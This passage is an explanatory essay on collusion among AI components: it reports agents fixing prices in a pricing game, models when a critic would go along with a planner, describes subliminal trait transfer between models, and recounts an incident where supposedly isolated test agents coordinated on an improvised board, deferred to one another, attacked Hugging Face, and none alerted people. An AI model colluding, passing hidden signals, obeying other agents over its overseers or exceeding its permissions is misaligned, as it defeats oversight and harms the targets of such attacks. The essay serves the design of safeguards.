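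In August 2026 Anthropic reported a pricing game with groups of three to eight agents. Each agent's goal was to maximize its own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents watched a public list of prices instead and matched one another to the penny.

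Anthropic also counts the second result as collusion. Matching prices alone wouldn't prove it, because sellers with equal costs who compete hard also end up at the same price, their cost. The evidence would have to be how far the matched price stayed above 10, which Anthropic's description doesn't give. Fish and colleagues' result is firmer on this point because they compared prices with the competitive level.

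The experiments show that closing the private channel isn't enough to prevent collusion when agents can see one another's actions. Using more agents may not prevent it either, since Anthropic saw collusion in groups of up to eight. The formula assumes that agents weigh future profits, but these agents may not have done so. They were trained on a lot of writing about business, much of which treats price wars as a mistake, and may have cooperated out of something closer to habit.

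### From sellers to a planner and its critic

A planner and critic differ from sellers in having different jobs, so it isn't obvious what they could gain from each other. The pricing condition extends to them if one separates its two ingredients. Let g be what a component gains each round by going along with the others, and w what it gains once by breaking ranks, after which it gains nothing more. Going along pays if

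δ ≥ 1 − g/w

For the sellers, g is Π/n and w is Π. A critic breaks the collusion by rejecting a harmful plan. Suppose it earns 1 for a correct rejection and 0.2 each time it lets a harmful plan through, perhaps because part of its reward depends on the savings. Collusion can then hold if δ is at least 0.8, meaning the critic expects to review five or more harmful plans.

The company can change all three quantities. If the critic has no stake in whether plans pass, g is 0 and the critic never gains by going along with the planner. If the critic shares an outcome reward and gets no reward for correct judgments, w is 0 and it gains by going along even on a single plan, without any agreement with the planner or threat from it. The company can also reduce δ by starting a fresh copy of the critic for each plan, with no memory of earlier plans and no later rounds to protect.

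However, fresh copies don't remove every link between rounds. If the company trains the critic on its past reviews, the weights carry what earlier copies learned, including which approvals earned reward. The formula also describes only a selfish critic, and one that wants to help other agents might approve a plan because the planner asked it to.

A planner also has less leverage than a seller, which can punish a rival's price cut by cutting its own price. A planner can do little to a critic that rejects its plans except submit more of them, and a limit on resubmissions prevents that. The pricing results are good evidence that models can coordinate tacitly when they interact repeatedly and profit from it, but weak evidence that an ordinary critic, with a separate reward and no memory, will protect a planner.

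### Hidden signals and models with a common origin

Restricting messages between components is difficult because models can pass information to one another in text that looks ordinary to a human reader. A free-text field in a plan can therefore carry more information than a human reader would notice. This only works if the recipient responds to the hidden signal. Copies of one model may do so without preparation, while separately trained models would more likely have to learn to, for instance through joint training.

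A related effect shows why a common origin matters. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and used only these to train a "student" that started as a copy of the same original model. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterward.

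Harmful traits passed to students in the same way. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that often gave malicious answers gave such answers to nearly 10% of a set of neutral questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. Students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers almost never did.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had started from different models. The researchers also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if both start with the same weights, a small training step toward the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher in general. The signal is thus more like a similarity between the two sets of weights, which training on almost any output can increase, than like a coded message.

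This happens through training. A model that only saw the lists in its context didn't acquire the trait. A planner therefore can't influence a critic with fixed weights through subliminal learning. But a company might train the critic on the planner's text to keep it familiar with the latest plans. If both come from the same base model, the critic could then acquire an unwanted tendency from plans that contain no trace of it, and inspecting the training data wouldn't reveal this. Starting the critic from a different base model would remove most of the risk.

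Anderson points to newer research on whether similar associations can spread between agents. If they can, they would be much harder to filter than openly harmful ideas. Researchers have so far found it easy to limit the spread of openly harmful ideas.

### When isolated agents found one another

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test run by OpenAI. The test involved thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents assigned work to others, and one coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents joined the attack.

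This was explicit agreement on a large scale, and nobody had instructed the agents to communicate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behavior to training. OpenAI trains models to delegate work and exchange information through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate, and OpenAI believes they were generalizing from training with the tool. OpenAI's technical report adds that training then reinforced this behavior. The more serious cases rose sharply during one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident.

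According to Anderson, OpenAI also attributes the agents' deference to other agents to subagent training, but the company's evidence concerns only communication. Agents certainly did defer to one another in the incident. When one agent hesitated over an action because it was unauthorized, another wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tests, because a coordinator had asked.

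Deference was only one motive. Wijk and colleagues had a model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as hoping to learn something about how their tests were scored, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labor, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. The categories overlap, and the researchers didn't have time to check the labels closely. Their investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behavior, so the training explanation is OpenAI's own.

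The incident is a hard test of Drexler's conditions, most of which were absent. One internal model did most of the work, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents could all read the same board, they interacted for days, and many were stuck on similar tasks. The large number of agents didn't prevent the attack, because it didn't need all of them. One agent recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, but the attack continued. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried.

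A single refusal did matter when the agents had decided to allow vetoes. One agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to data, and first asked the others to consent or veto. Another vetoed the email as manipulative, and the first agent apparently dropped the idea. This agrees with Drexler's view that collusion is fragile when everyone has to consent. But the agents had made the veto rule themselves and could have ignored it, so in a divided system the scaffold should enforce the rule.

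The agents' generosity is harder to fit into his argument. He asked what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most selfish system. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, and many agents gave up chances at their own tests to help others. Relying on competing interests to prevent collusion could fail if training has made the components cooperative.

The agents had reduced safeguards and very large budgets, many had impossible tasks, and no critic had to approve their actions, so an ordinary planner and critic may not behave like this. But the company can't assume that components are isolated just because it gave them no communication channel. They may be able to communicate through anything that one can write and another can read.

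### Telling collusion from an honest mistake

If a critic approves a harmful plan, swapping components can help the company tell whether the critic was cooperating with the planner or simply missed the problem. Suppose the critic passes 40 of 100 harmful plans from the company's planner, but only 10 of 100 similar plans from an unrelated model. The company could then show the same 200 plans to a separately trained critic of similar accuracy. If the second critic also passes about 40 of the planner's plans, those plans are probably harder to judge. If it passes only about 10, the problem is specific to the original planner and critic together.

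Even then, the two models could share a blind spot rather than be signaling to each other. Rewriting the planner's plans in neutral language, with every step unchanged, would help distinguish these explanations. The approval rate should stay high if the models share a blind spot about the steps themselves. If it falls back toward 10%, the original wording was raising it, though that may be only because the planner writes persuasively.
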